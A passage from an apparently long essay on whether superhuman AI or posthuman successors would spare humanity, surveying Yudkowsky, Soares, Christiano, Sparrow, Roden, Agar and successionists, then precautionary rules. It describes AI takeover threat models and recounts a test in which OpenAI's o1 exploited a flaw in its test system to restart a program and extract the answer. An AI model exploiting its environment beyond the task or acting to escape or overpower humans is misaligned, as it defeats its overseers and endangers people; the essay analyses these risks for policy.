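Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would kill everybody. The book's online supplement answers the departure argument in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, arguing that successors could use both Earth and space. Humans have plenty of other land, but they still cut down the forests where chimpanzees live. They do this for the wood, without any hostility towards chimpanzees, and both species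 of chimpanzee are endangered.

Leaving people alone would require a powerful AI to give up a small amount of resources, so it would need a reason to do it, and it might have reasons not to. An AI that started on Earth would find its nearest raw materials here, and might ruin the planet on the way to the few solar systems it wanted. People who had built one superintelligence could also build another, which might compete with the first.

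Successors who feared a rival could guard people instead of killing them if guarding took few resources. In *But why would the AI kill us?* (2023), Soares argues that taking people apart would be easier than monitoring them, since clever people would try to evade the monitors. The researcher Carl Shulman replied in the discussion that even several superintelligent police officers per human would take few resources compared with keeping the human alive.

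Yudkowsky and Soares reply that a single open-ended desire would be enough to keep a successor from being satisfied. People want only so much oxygen, but many would go on improving the world for as long as it was easy. Even an AI that wanted only to paint a particular car red could use more resources to make sure the car was red and to defend it against anyone who might paint it blue. The car example assumes an agent that pursues every tiny gain in certainty. People usually check once or twice that they have locked the door and then go out, and engineers might build a successor that also stopped checking.

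In an earlier essay, *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), Yudkowsky answers that developers would not stop after building an AI that left people alone. If OpenAI made an AI that escaped into the woods with a single solar panel and bothered no one, the company would call it a failure and make another. Developers would likewise keep building after a group of machines left, so the departure would protect people only from that group.

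Yudkowsky also thinks that training AI on hard problems makes it persistent. In a security test of OpenAI's model o1, the program that o1 was supposed to break into had failed to start. The model found another fault in the test system, used it to start a new copy of the program, and had the copy print the answer. This is good evidence of persistence in a task set by people, but much weaker evidence of what an AI would do with a planet it didn't need.

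### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Both sides rely on the same number. At the Earth's distance from the Sun, d, sunlight is spread over a sphere with an area of 4πd². The Earth blocks a disc with an area of πR², where R is its radius. The share of sunlight that it intercepts is therefore

πR² / 4πd² = (R / 2d)²

The Earth has a radius of 6,371 kilometres and orbits 149.6 million kilometres from the Sun, so it intercepts about 4.5 parts in ten billion of the Sun's light. If successors surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), leaving a gap to keep the Earth in sunlight would reduce the energy they collect by that fraction.

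People who expect successors to spare the Earth take the number as evidence that a little goodwill would be enough. Yudkowsky uses it to argue that successors would need a motive to give up even that small a share. He points out that the same share of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is $77, and that Arnault will not send $77 to a stranger just because he is rich.

One reader of the essay objected that people would be asking to keep something, not to receive a gift. Suppose you founded a company that made $77 a year, and Arnault seized it and built it into one that made $170 billion. If you then asked for a pension of $77 a year to avoid starving, he would probably agree. The pension is a better comparison, but it works because most people have a sense of fairness, which is a motive. Yudkowsky's narrow point still holds. Successors who would give up very little by leaving humans what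 they need would require only a weak motive to do so, but something would still have to give them that motive.

The calculation also assumes that successors have already captured all of the Sun's output. Before then, the Earth would be a much larger share of what they could reach, so successors that start on Earth would give up the most by sparing people at the beginning. An AI economy confined to the Earth's surface would have to forgo a great deal of land, ore and electricity to leave people what they have now, whereas machines in the asteroid belt would lose very little by staying away.

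*On Eating the Sun* treats the Sun's mass as the resource, which again changes how much successors would have to give up to spare the Earth. The theoretical limits on a computer's speed and memory rise with its energy, and most of that energy is in its mass. Successors who took the Sun apart to build computers could not spare the Earth by leaving a gap for sunlight. They would have to leave the Sun alone, giving up nearly all of the resource, or light the Earth artificially. Somebody would still have to care enough to provide the light, though a billion years of it would use only about three parts in a hundred trillion of the energy in the Sun's mass, or a few parts in a trillion if they got the energy by fusion.

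### Whether a little concern is enough

Soares's post *But why would the AI kill us?* argues that an AI with no concern for people would kill them, if only by using up the sunlight. The AI researcher Paul Christiano replied in the comments that he doubted an AI would be completely indifferent. He guessed that killing everyone would increase an AI's resources by between one part in a trillion and one part in a billion. The main drawback of sparing people would be having to industrialize in a way that kept the Earth habitable, which he thought would cause a delay closer to a month than a year. For successors who planned ten billion years ahead, a month would be about one part in 120 billion.

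When so small a share of resources is at stake, even very weak preferences become decisive. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100, and people spend far more than that on protecting landscapes they will never see. In 2003 NASA steered its Galileo probe into Jupiter to avoid contaminating Europa, a moon that may have no life. Christiano thinks preferences form through a messy process, so most minds would probably care at least slightly, whether positively or negatively, about the civilization that created them.

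He still put the chance that an AI takeover would kill billions of people at about one half. His main reason was conflict among AI systems. A whole society of successors would lose almost nothing from a month's delay, but one that was fighting another might lose everything by falling a few days behind. AI systems that were not yet very powerful might also kill people because they had no other sure way to keep humans from interfering.

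Yudkowsky and Soares reply in *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?* that an AI would have to care in exactly the right way. People who love nature might still get rid of the mosquitoes that kill children, and an AI that wanted to preserve humanity might likewise remove whatever it disliked in humanity. An AI that wanted people to get what they want might grant every wish, including someone's wish for everyone's death. It might also hold humanity to the values of the 2020s for ever. Wei Dai, a reader of Yudkowsky's essay, worried that if a trillionth of an AI's preferences could favour protecting the weak, another trillionth could favour watching enemies suffer. Christiano had set such preferences aside because he claimed only that indifference is unlikely.

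The slight-concern argument is a good reply to the claim that an AI would kill everyone for a trivial gain, but it gives little reason to expect that humans would live well. An AI with abundant resources could act on a faint dislike of humans as easily as on a faint kindness. Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* takes a middle position, arguing that a takeover would probably kill a large share of people but that literal extinction is unlikely. One commenter on Soares's post first estimated a 50 per cent chance that a takeover would kill more than 99 per cent of people, and later lowered the estimate to perhaps 20 per cent. These estimates rest on arguments and intuitions, and there are no past takeovers to check them against.

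### What people would have to sell

People might survive as trading partners instead. Economists since David Ricardo have known that two countries can both gain from trade even if one of them is better at making everything. In an example from Yudkowsky's essay, Freedonia needs six hours to make ten hot dogs and four hours to make fifteen buns, while Sylvania needs ten hours for either batch. If each makes thirty hot dogs and thirty buns for itself, Freedonia works 26 hours and Sylvania 50. If Freedonia makes extra buns and swaps thirty of them for fifteen Sylvanian hot dogs, Freedonia works 25 hours and Sylvania 45.

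But this assumes that Sylvania keeps its land and its people go on living there. Ricardo compared trade with no trade, not with conquest. Horses could still pull things after lorries and tractors arrived, but their work was often worth less than their feed, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from more than twenty million in the 1910s to about three million by 1960. Trade would protect people only if what they made with their land and sunlight was worth more to successors than what successors could make with the same land and sunlight, or if taking these would cost more than buying them.

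People can do more about what successors would lose by taking resources from humans. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, the philosopher Will MacAskill recommends training AI systems to be very averse to risk, paying them for their work, and creating institutions through which humans can make credible contracts with them. An AI that cared little about anything beyond its first million dollars (an illustrative sum) would prefer a guaranteed million to an even chance of ruling the world or being shut down. This works while people can pay the AI and it has something to lose by rebelling. Separation weakens both conditions, so the AI would need another reason to keep a contract it had signed beforehand.

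Successors' concern for their reputations might provide that support. Another reader of Yudkowsky's essay suggested that an AI might spare people because doing so would take few resources and would show other powerful agents, perhaps alien ones, that it does not turn on those who helped it. Harming humans would damage the AI's reputation only if those agents regarded humans as parties to a bargain rather than as objects.

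Successors might also keep people in case they turned out to be useful. *Epistle to the Successor* argues that preserving the biosphere might take fewer resources than destroying it and recreating it later, and that recreated humans would be less inclined to trust whoever had destroyed them. *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence* answers arguments of this kind by pointing out that conserving three-toed sloths would take only a few thousand of them, not a billion, and the same might be true of humans.

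### Whether advanced successors would stay compact

In *Against the Empire* (2008), the astronomer Milan Ćirković disputes the assumption that advanced civilizations keep expanding. He contrasts an "empire-state" that spreads from star to star with a "city-state" that stays compact and learns to use its resources more efficiently. Humans filled the Earth partly because natural selection favours organisms that occupy new territory and leave many offspring. Minds that could copy themselves at will and had no genes to pass on might lose those motives. Expansion also makes it hard for a civilization to compute efficiently, because signals between stars take years, and conquest takes far more resources than settling empty land.

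Ćirković adds that astronomers have found no galactic empires, although the median Earth-like planet in our galaxy is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth. He considers this only weak support.

Motives to expand that began with natural selection could outlast it, and resources are useful for most other goals too. Even if only a few successors kept expanding, they could come to outnumber the rest. Ćirković's city-state uses all the energy resources of its own planetary system. Successors who built one around our Sun would deprive the Earth of sunlight, even if they never expanded to other stars.

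### Chimpanzees, ants and wolves

Nobody has observed a separated successor, so much of the debate relies on comparisons with animals. Forecasters often start from a reference class, a set of past cases that resemble the new one. In *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, Freitas-Groff (2023) collects such classes for superhuman AI, while acknowledging that such AI is in a real sense unprecedented. The forecast depends heavily on which class the forecaster picks.

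Humans need farmland, fresh water and a stable climate. Like chimpanzees, they therefore need large areas that a stronger party could use for something else. Loggers enter chimpanzee habitat because the trees they want are there, so the comparison fits an AI economy on Earth much better than one in the asteroid belt.

The success of ants alongside people, who mostly ignore them, is weak evidence that humans would do well alongside successors that ignored them. Ants are small, breed quickly and can live in a crack in the pavement, whereas humans need farmland. The comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because successors could probably talk to us if they wanted to. The researcher Katja Grace has pointed out that ants could do useful jobs for people, and that the main obstacle is that nobody can explain the jobs to them.

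Some species also benefit from each other. Ethiopian wolves walk among herds of gelada monkeys and mostly leave the young monkeys alone, apparently because the wolves catch more rodents there. The arrangement is stable because wolves cannot invent a better way to catch rodents, but successors could invent substitutes for whatever people did for them.

People have never harmed or even noticed most kinds of plankton, but counting relationships between humans and living species would overstate how often the weaker side survives, because it leaves out the species that died out after humans arrived. Australia and the Americas lost most of their largest mammals after people reached them, though researchers disagree about how much of this was due to climate. Such comparisons are less useful for estimating the odds than for suggesting what to check, such as whether the stronger side wants the land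 the weaker side lives on.

### Living by permission

Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, argues that even if successors looked after people kindly for ever, this would be a disaster for human freedom. He draws on Philip Pettit, a philosopher in the republican tradition, which holds that free people have no master. According to Pettit, one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in certain choices open to the other. Power is arbitrary if those who hold it can use it without regard to the interests or opinions of the people affected. A tax that citizens can effectively challenge is not arbitrary. A kind owner who lets a dog roam the house still dominates the dog, because he can shut the door whenever he likes.

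Sparrow argues that even if an AI were certain never to want to harm people, they would still depend on its wishes unless it *could not* want to harm them. He doubts that anyone could build such a limit into a superintelligence. If someone did, the AI might be stuck with a mistaken idea of what was good for people. He also applies Pettit's "eyeball test", which people pass if they can look one another in the eye without fear or flattery. People living at the mercy of successors would have good reason to flatter them.

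The objection also applies outside guardianship. Because the capacity to interfere is enough for domination, successors who had left for the asteroid belt would still dominate people to some extent if they could come back and do as they pleased. But Pettit's definition allows for degrees. Successors who needed months to return, and would lose valuable trade by attacking, would have less power over daily life than successors who ran the electricity grid. Many small countries live next to much stronger ones that are held back in roughly similar ways.

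Sparrow is right that kindness does not make people free, but he goes too far in calling the effort to create friendly AI a distraction. If people failed to prevent a superintelligence, its kindness would matter enormously to them. Sparrow allows that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become its pets.

### The premises that evidence could bear on

Officials could learn the most about what each side needs. Engineers can work out which materials and energy sources a successor industry uses, whether people depend on the same ones, and how hard it would be to seize them. This would help officials judge whether successors would leave or share the same ground with people, and whether they would trade with people or displace them. Officials can also partly observe competition among successors, which Christiano thinks is the most likely cause of mass death, by counting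 the independent groups building such machines and checking whether they have agreed on anything.

Motives are harder to check. Tests can show whether present AI systems stop when a task is done and keep agreements that have become inconvenient. But Yudkowsky notes that a friend with modest ambitions has never had the chance to rule the universe, so his modesty proves less than it seems. Similarly, even if successors behaved well while they needed people, no test done then could fully show what they would do once they could act without risk.

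The machine settlement starts far from Earth, so the licensing authority should ask what might bring the machines back. They might return for the processors that Earth ships to them. Earth could bargain by threatening to stop the shipments, but that power also gives the machines a reason to seize or copy the factories, and the authority would have to weigh the advantage against the risk. The enhanced children will live under the same laws as everybody else, so their leaving is hardly an issue. The ministry should worry more that they will dominate unenhanced people, and could track whether unenhanced people still win court cases and elections against them.

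## Judging the value of a posthuman world beforehand

Even if the ministry somehow learned how enhanced people would live in two hundred years and how they would treat everybody else, it would still have to decide whether that outcome was good. Roden thinks people can judge this properly only once posthumans exist, which leads him to a conclusion that sounds reckless.

### Roden's case for making posthumans

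His way out of the posthuman impasse has roughly five steps:

1. People whose technical work might produce posthumans ought to assess whether the results would be good or bad.
2. Nobody can tell what posthumans would be like until some exist.
3. People can therefore assess posthumans only after a disconnection has happened.
4. Anyone who ought to assess something has an interest in bringing about the circumstances in which they can do so.
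5. People therefore have an interest in making posthumans, or in becoming posthuman themselves.

Roden puts the third step more strongly in the abstract of his 2013 paper than in the body. In the abstract, he writes that the only way to evaluate the posthuman condition would be to witness posthumans emerge. In the body, he says that we "may be in a better position" to judge afterwards, and that we have an interest in making posthumans where this would probably make them easier to understand. The cautious version is more plausible, but it allows that people might learn something useful before posthumans exist. And if another country were already producing posthumans, an observer could study them without producing any more.

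The duty to assess in the first step applies only if people do the work that leads to posthumans. A drug company ought to test the medicines it sells, but this gives it no reason to invent another one, and it could also meet the duty by selling nothing. People could likewise avoid the work that leads to posthumans and have nothing to assess. Roden would reply that nobody knows which work that is, so avoiding it would mean giving up most technology. This reply works for obscure research, but less well for a consortium that has applied for a licence to launch self-copying machines.

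Wanting to learn about something is also a weak reason to bring it about. For example, climatologists would learn a great deal from a nuclear war, but that is a weak reason to start one. Roden accepts that people may have reasons against making posthumans, and he discusses one of them, the precautionary principle, at the end of his paper.

Timing is a bigger problem, because information can improve a decision only if it arrives while the decision is still open. If the licensing authority let the machines become independent to find out whether they made good neighbours, it would get the answer when it could no longer stop them. The answer might still help with a second settlement, since the first case of an emergent process lets people predict later ones. But the first experiment would then have to be small enough to contain, and beings that people could contain would hardly have disconnected.

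People could learn a good deal before that point, because a being can be very strange and still depend on human society. Roden's wordless thinkers would need human electricians and doctors for some time, during which their relatives could get to know them. The interpreters he imagines between the two societies would be most useful during this period. People can also judge some worlds from a description. If they had a reliable forecast that every successor would live in constant agony, they could see what was wrong with that without creating one.

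### Who would be entitled to decide

In a passage from his book quoted by Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Roden says that what looks like a moral danger from our side of a disconnection might be a chance to explore valuable states of being that we don't yet know about. But disconnection might also lead to states worse than any that people have suffered, and Roden gives no reason to expect the good surprises to outnumber the bad ones.

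Roden's more interesting reply, made in 2018, is that we cannot deliberate about becoming posthuman without pre-empting the deliberation, because becoming posthuman would change who has the right to decide. A parliament that created posthumans might create beings with as much right to a say as its own members, but it could not consult them first. If it went ahead, it would change the electorate, and if it refused, it would let humans alone settle a question about who should count. Roden concludes that a "state politics" of disconnection is impossible.

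Electorates have changed their own membership before. In 1893 New Zealand's parliament, which only men had elected, gave women the vote, and few people think it lacked the authority to change who could vote next time. The comparison is imperfect because the women already existed and tens of thousands of them had signed petitions. Posthumans cannot petition before they exist, although there is also nobody yet to complain of being left out. It seems reasonable for existing people to decide whether to create posthumans, as couples decide whether to have children, but much less reasonable for them to decide everything about the posthumans' lives afterwards.

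Roden's point also weakens his own argument. If making posthumans replaces the people who judge, or the standards they judge by, then an assessment made afterwards will come from different people or rest on different standards, and it will not give the original judges the evidence they were waiting for.

### Choices that change the chooser

The philosopher L. A. Paul has studied this difficulty as it arises for individuals. Her 2014 book *Transformative Experience* opens with a thought experiment in which you are offered the chance to become a vampire. Your friends have accepted and warmly recommend it, but they are vampires now, so it is hard to know how much to trust their advice.

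Paul calls an experience transformative if it teaches someone what something is like, which they could not have learned otherwise, and also changes what they care about. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science gives her example of durian, a fruit whose taste nobody can work out from being told that it smells of dead rats. Tasting durian changes only what a person knows, while having a child, Paul's main example, often changes their priorities as well.

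Decision theorists usually recommend the option with the highest expected value, which they find by multiplying the value v of each possible outcome by its probability p and adding up the results:

expected value = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + …

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes three ways in which a transformative choice can undermine this calculation. The chooser may be unable to assign values to the outcomes, because those values depend on what the outcomes are like to experience. Even if they could, they might value the outcomes differently afterwards, and it is unclear which values to use. And the change might be so great that they no longer regard the person who benefits as themselves. The philosopher Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian socialist, heir to a large estate, who tells his wife to think of him as no longer existing if he ever loses his ideals.

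Paul's critics think people can still choose rationally. Elizabeth Harman argues that someone who has helped to bring up a much younger sibling has some evidence of what parenthood is like. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box that gives everyone who looks inside a good experience they cannot describe. Looking seems perfectly sensible. Paul replies that a person who relies on such reports is not basing the choice on what the experience would be like for them. She thinks that for a decision as personal as parenthood to be authentic, they should assign the values themselves.

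That reply has much less force when the chooser is a government. A minister deciding about other people's lives ought not to rely on how the results would feel to her, and it would be odd to criticize her for using statistics. Paul's objection to Richard Pettigrew is also weaker when applied to a government. Pettigrew proposes that a person estimate how their preferences are likely to change, and then combine the values of their past, present and future selves in a weighted sum. Paul objects that this treats one's future self like a third party. Future citizens really are third parties, so the objection gives a government less reason to reject the method.

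But a government meets a problem that Paul's parents do not. Suppose a country must decide whether to allow a treatment that stops ageing. By the values of its present citizens, allowing the treatment scores 40 out of 100 and banning it scores 60. By the values of the ageless citizens who would live there afterwards, allowing it scores 90 and banning it 30 (all these figures are illustrative). If the government gives a weight of w to the later values and 1 − w to the present ones, it should allow the treatment when

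40(1 − w) + 90w > 60(1 − w) + 30w

This is true whenever w is more than one quarter. But the ageless citizens will exist only if the government allows the treatment. If it bans the treatment, later citizens will grow up in a country where everyone ages, and they may be just as pleased with the ban. Blackford (2021), in *Destiny and Desire*, points out that a nation might come to welcome consequences of a policy that it would once have rejected, because the policy has changed the nation's standards. If each policy tends to produce people who approve of it, their expected approval is a poor reason for choosing either one.

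Expected regret is more informative than expected approval. If even the people a policy had shaped would wish nobody had adopted it, it would fail by their standards as well as ours. An official can therefore give a great deal of weight to a forecast that posthumans would not be glad to exist, but little to a forecast that they would.

A whole society also has fewer people to ask. Blackford notes that someone who trains as a doctor can talk to doctors, whereas nobody has yet undergone radical enhancement. He calls it "doubly unknown" because it would change people and nobody has seen how. Even the first reports could mislead, because the first ageless people would probably be volunteers who had always wanted to live for centuries. The philosopher Sarah Moss argues that people cannot apply a statistic to themselves until they know they are not exceptions to it, so people who never had that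 wish may not be able to rely on the volunteers' reports.

Blackford does not conclude that people should stay as they are. He points out that if our ancestors had foreseen changes we now welcome, such as the decline of many sexual taboos, they might have prevented them. He favours starting with small enhancements and assessing each one, which would give later citizens someone to ask about the earlier changes.

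### Values that belong to a species

Nicholas Agar thinks people have a good reason to refuse some of these changes, however well they turn out for posthumans. In *Truly Human Enhancement*, he accepts moderate enhancement, which improves abilities to levels within or close to what is possible for humans now, but rejects radical enhancement, which goes far beyond those levels. In *Humanity's End* (2010), he bases this rejection on what he calls species relativism, the view that members of one species can properly value experiences that have no value for members of another.

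In sport, for example, crowds pay to watch people run a hundred metres in ten seconds, although a cheetah would do it in about six, because they care about what a human body can do. Runners who gave themselves a cheetah's legs might win every race but lose most of what they had liked about running. Agar fears a similar loss in more important parts of life. He suspects that people who never aged would become terrified of accidents, and that very long lives might weaken their attachment to the people and causes they now love.

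This makes refusal rational even without proof that posthuman lives are worse. A person can turn down a job in another city because they would lose their friends, even if they were certain to make new ones. Agar is not hostile to biotechnology in general. Bronstein (2010), in *Book review*, recalls that Agar had earlier defended parents' use of enhancement as long as it enriched their children's life plans and did not narrow them.

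Blackford doubts that a shared set of human values can support all this. People agree on the importance of survival, security and love for their families, but beyond roughly that minimum they disagree, often permanently. Many also dislike being limited. If it is human to want a longer life and a better memory, human values will sometimes be a reason for radical enhancement. Agar accepts that people want such things, but replies that they may lose other things they value by getting them. He may be right about some enhancements, but he would have to show it case by case. His worry about accidents, for instance, is a guess about psychology, and Blackford calls it speculative.

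Species relativism also has little bearing on successors who replace nobody. If machines build a civilization in the asteroid belt while humans continue as before, no human has given up a human life to make it possible. Agar's argument is strongest for people deciding whether to change themselves and weakest for successors who would be entirely new.

### Whose welfare counts, and for how much

Many philosophers reject the idea that value depends on species. On a simple welfare view, pain is bad whoever feels it, and a good life is good whether the person living it has neurons or circuits. The philosopher Allen Buchanan adds that people already judge human nature to be partly good and partly bad, so their standard of goodness must be somewhat independent of human nature. He therefore sees nothing wrong with changing the bad parts if we can do so without endangering the good ones.

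People who take this kind of impartial view would welcome posthumans, but the view may be dangerous for humans. Most people think a person matters more than a mouse, partly because of what a person's mind can do. If posthuman minds were as far beyond ours as ours are beyond a mouse's, posthumans might matter more than we do.

Buchanan denied this in a 2009 paper, *Moral Status and Human Enhancement*. He treats being a person as a threshold. On his view, anyone who can reason about what to do and answer to others for it has full moral status, and being better at these things does not raise that status, just as a forty-year-old is no more an adult in law than a twenty-year-old. Agar replied that a higher threshold could exist even if we can't describe it, since a mouse could not describe ours. He argues that beings above it might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people in an emergency,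 and that this is a reason not to create them.

Nobody has identified an ability that would raise a being above persons in this way, and the comparison with mice does not show that there is one. Buchanan's view seems the safer basis for law. But equal status would protect people less than it might seem to. Suppose a hospital has one dose of a drug and two patients, one of whom would live two more years and the other forty. Many doctors would give it to the second patient without thinking that he had a higher status. If the second patient were a posthuman who would live another ten thousand years, the same reasoning would favour him over a human with forty years left, and a doctor who added up years would favour him over 249 such humans. To protect people from this, a society would need a rule that limits how far one person's larger interests can outweigh another's.

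According to the publisher's summary of *Humanity's End*, Agar also fears that posthumans would tyrannize humans. This could happen whether or not posthumans had a higher moral status, since tyrants have seldom needed proof of higher status before oppressing others.

### Worthy successors

Some people think humans should be willing to give way to better minds. Richard Sutton, who pioneered reinforcement learning (a way of training AI by rewarding it for success), has imagined AIs taking over and killing everyone, and asked "is it so bad that humans are not the final form of intelligent life". Yudkowsky and Soares quote him in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities other than humans?*, part of the online supplement to their book, along with a report that Google co-founder Larry Page called Elon Musk a "specieist" for siding with humans against digital life.

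Sutton's question combines two issues, being succeeded and being killed. Most parents hope their children will outlive them but would object to being murdered by them. Someone can accept that humanity won't last forever, and even look forward to what comes next, without excusing whoever kills the people alive at the time. Sutton is right that earlier species gave way to later ones, but whether that was good is a separate question.

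The AI market researcher Daniel Faggella has developed the idea further. TechTarget's *A vision of an AI future that might not include humans* reports that he defines a "worthy successor" as one that would be cleverer and more capable than all of humanity, better at surviving, and "subsequently" of greater moral value. According to *The people who want AI to replace humanity*, he told a guest at his invitation-only symposium in New York who wanted AI to remain a tool that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed.

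This is still a minority position, at least in public. *The "Merge" With AI Has Already Begun* (Torres, 2026) quotes a message of 1 May 2026 in which Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the company wants to build tools to elevate people, "not entities to replace them".

The word "subsequently" in Faggella's definition is doubtful, because a successor could be very good at surviving without being the kind of thing whose survival matters. Faggella has himself said that a worthy successor would need consciousness, and whether sentience matters came up again in a January 2026 conversation published by NonZero Newsletter (2026). But if consciousness is needed, capability does not guarantee moral value, and somebody would have to check for each separately.

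*Alignment and succession*, an essay first published on the blog No Set Gauge, argues against trying to find a single quantity that successors would have more of. One problem with choosing complexity is that a standard measure of it is highest for random noise. Faggella calls his ultimate value "potentia", which the essay dismisses as a new word for an old problem. One reader replied that potentia is better understood as life becoming richer in ways that respect individuals, and that asking what makes a successor worthy does not assume that AI will replace us. This reading of potentia is more attractive, but it is hard to reconcile with a definition that compares one entity with all of humanity.

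Yudkowsky and Soares accept much of the successionists' outlook. They care about minds of any kind, and think humanity should build superintelligence one day. But they object that a superintelligence built soon would probably not share this outlook. In a parable by Soares, an AI kills everyone on Earth and in nearby alien civilizations, then fills galaxy after galaxy with puppet shows. The shows are complex, since no two are alike, but no conscious being is there to watch them. People who want a varied future therefore have a reason not to hand it to a mind that would leave no room for anyone else. The argument depends on a forecast about what such an AI would want, so it could be rejected by someone who thinks advanced minds naturally become kind. Still, one can oppose building a successor now without thinking that only humans matter, as Yudkowsky and Soares do.

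Other critics favour humans as such. The essay *Why I am not a successionist* prefers a future in which our actual descendants spread over the planets to one in which AI does it better, even if the human future has less objective value. A reader of *Alignment and succession* replied that he felt no more attached to humans 10,000 years from now than to posthuman AI of that time, because he expected neither to share his values. It seems a reasonable person could hold either attitude. People may favour their own families without claiming that those families are better than others, and they may also decide to have no children.

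Even someone who cares only about total value, though, has little reason to want humans replaced. If successors would be much more valuable than humans, that is a reason to add them alongside humans. Once successors could collect most of the Sun's light, removing humans would add very little value, unless the two could not safely share the solar system.

### A list that does not depend on one theory

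An official cannot wait for philosophers to choose among these standards, but can look for conclusions that most of the standards support. The official can describe a possible world one feature at a time, evaluate each feature by every standard, and mark the features for which the results differ. Astral Codex Ten's *Should The Future Be Human?* discusses some useful features, including consciousness, separate individuals, art and curiosity.

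| Feature of the posthuman world | Verdict | Main doubt or disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| People alive today die or lose what they need to live | Bad on nearly every view | Sutton asks whether it would be so bad |
| Successors suffer severely | Bad on nearly every view | People might not recognize the suffering |
| Nobody is conscious | Bad on nearly every view | Some people value intelligence or complexity for its own sake |
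| Successors themselves regret that anyone made them | Bad on nearly every view | Their makers could have designed them never to regret anything |
| One mind prevents all others from existing | Bad on most views | Some would accept whichever mind won |
| Conscious beings go on making art and discoveries | Good on nearly every view | Agar could add that it might be good only for them |
| Humans no longer make the important decisions | Disputed | Republicans such as Sparrow object even to kind rulers, while successionists may welcome them |
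| Humans die out peacefully and leave only artificial successors | Disputed | It depends on whether human descendants matter more than others |
| Successors give up ageing, family life or separate selves | Disputed | Species relativists may see a loss where a welfare view sees none |
| Successors' interests outweigh those of humans | Disputed | It depends on moral status and on how one adds up interests |

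Every standard in the table is a human one, and Roden could object to that. But Blackford finds it plausible that people have no alternative to acting on the values they have now. The shared verdicts could be mistaken, but an official who acts on them does not have to rely on a single theory. Engineering evidence will not settle the disputed features, so they need a political decision.

The consortium might tell the licensing authority that its machines would fill the asteroid belt with a new and valuable form of life. The authority should not count this as a benefit, because nobody knows whether the machines would be conscious, and on nearly every view a belt full of machines that felt nothing would be worth no more than its metal. It should not assume that they would feel nothing either, so it could require the consortium to check the prototypes for signs of distress before launch. The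 table also gives the authority a reason to ask how much of the belt the machines would leave for anyone else. People disagree about whether humans should keep control of such an industry forever. That is a question for the legislature, but a launch that made the machines independent would settle it without a vote.

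## Choosing a precautionary rule

Officials turn to the precautionary principle to deal with outcomes such as a launch that settles the question of human control without a vote. The principle is a family of rules for acting against a serious harm before anyone has proved that it will happen. Past mistakes explain much of the rules' appeal. Regulators disregarded the danger of asbestos for years because nobody had proved that it caused lung disease. By the time scientists had proof, it was often too late to prevent the damage.

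The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* compares two well-known versions. In the Rio Declaration of 1992, governments agreed that when serious or irreversible damage threatens the environment, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. This rules out one excuse for doing nothing but doesn't specify what to do. The Wingspread statement of 1998, by about 35 scientists, lawyers, policymakers and environmentalists, goes further by calling for precautionary measures and putting the burden of proof on whoever proposes the activity. Under Rio, the licensing authority could not approve the machine settlement merely because nobody had proved that the machines would be dangerous. Under Wingspread, the consortium would have to make a case that they were safe, though the statement doesn't specify how strong that case must be.

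### A rule that demands proof of safety

The strictest rule would forbid any technology whose long-range effects are uncertain. It would stop the machine settlement. Roden argues that nobody can show in advance that a disconnection will not go very wrong, because its effects could not be predicted before it happened.

The same rule would forbid almost every other decision about technology, including the decision to give a technology up. People depend on technical systems, so Roden thinks that abandoning them might be as disastrous in the long run as keeping them. Synthetic fertilizer, for example, helps grow the food of roughly half the world's population. Nobody can prove that it is safe for farmers either to keep using it forever or to stop, so the rule defeats itself by forbidding both.

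In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) makes the same complaint about strong precautionary rules in general. He thinks they should be rejected because they forbid inaction, strict regulation and everything in between, and so lead "in no directions at all". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies that this objection holds only if any risk, however small, can trigger the rule, and if acting and not acting are about equally risky. Most versions require a serious threat, and the risks on the two sides are often very unequal.

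Supporters of the strict rule could also apply it only to new activities. That removes the contradiction, but it treats present arrangements as safe. A country that refused every new medicine would follow this rule while its patients kept dying of old diseases. Exempting existing activities is easier to defend for the settlement than for medicine, because nobody yet depends on metal from the asteroid belt.

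### The proactionary principle

The transhumanist philosopher Max More proposed an opposing rule in 2004. His proactionary principle values people's freedom to innovate and puts the burden of proof on those who want to restrict a technology. Under it, officials should rely on science instead of popular fears, count the benefits a restriction would prevent, keep their measures in proportion to the likely harm, and deal with known threats before hypothetical ones.

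More is right that restrictions can do harm that few people notice. If a regulator delays a good drug by two years, nobody can name the patients it would have saved. But his preference for known threats works badly here. No disconnection has ever happened, so every threat from one is hypothetical and would rank below any proven nuisance. More also gives irreversible effects priority over temporary ones, which conflicts with his preference for known threats when nobody has seen the irreversible effect.

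His approach suits technologies whose makers can correct their mistakes, as when a car company recalls a model with faulty brakes. The consortium could not recall machines that no longer depended on it.

Who bears the burden of proof also affects how much people find out about safety. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, argues that a company that must show its product is safe has a reason to study it. If the law presumes safety until somebody proves otherwise, the company may prefer not to study it. Arcuri suggests sharing the burden, so that opponents give some evidence of serious danger and proponents supply information about the activity. This seems fair for the settlement, since the consortium knows far more about its machines than anyone else.

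### When the worst case should decide

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner looked for a moderate rule that would fit cases in which most people already favour precaution. He began with maximin, the rule of choosing the option whose worst result is least bad. Maximin is too cautious to use everywhere. If one option yields either 7 or 6 and another yields either 15 or 5, someone following maximin would choose the first, giving up a possible gain of 8 to avoid a possible loss of 1.

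Gardiner therefore argued in 2006 that maximin is reasonable only when a situation meets four conditions, which he adapted from the political philosopher John Rawls. The conditions fit one of the two running cases better than the other.

| Gardiner's condition | Machine settlement | Enhancement programme |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can give reliable probabilities | Met | Met for effects on society, less so for medical side effects |
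| People care relatively little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees | Disputed | Doubtful, since parents may care a great deal about their children's abilities |
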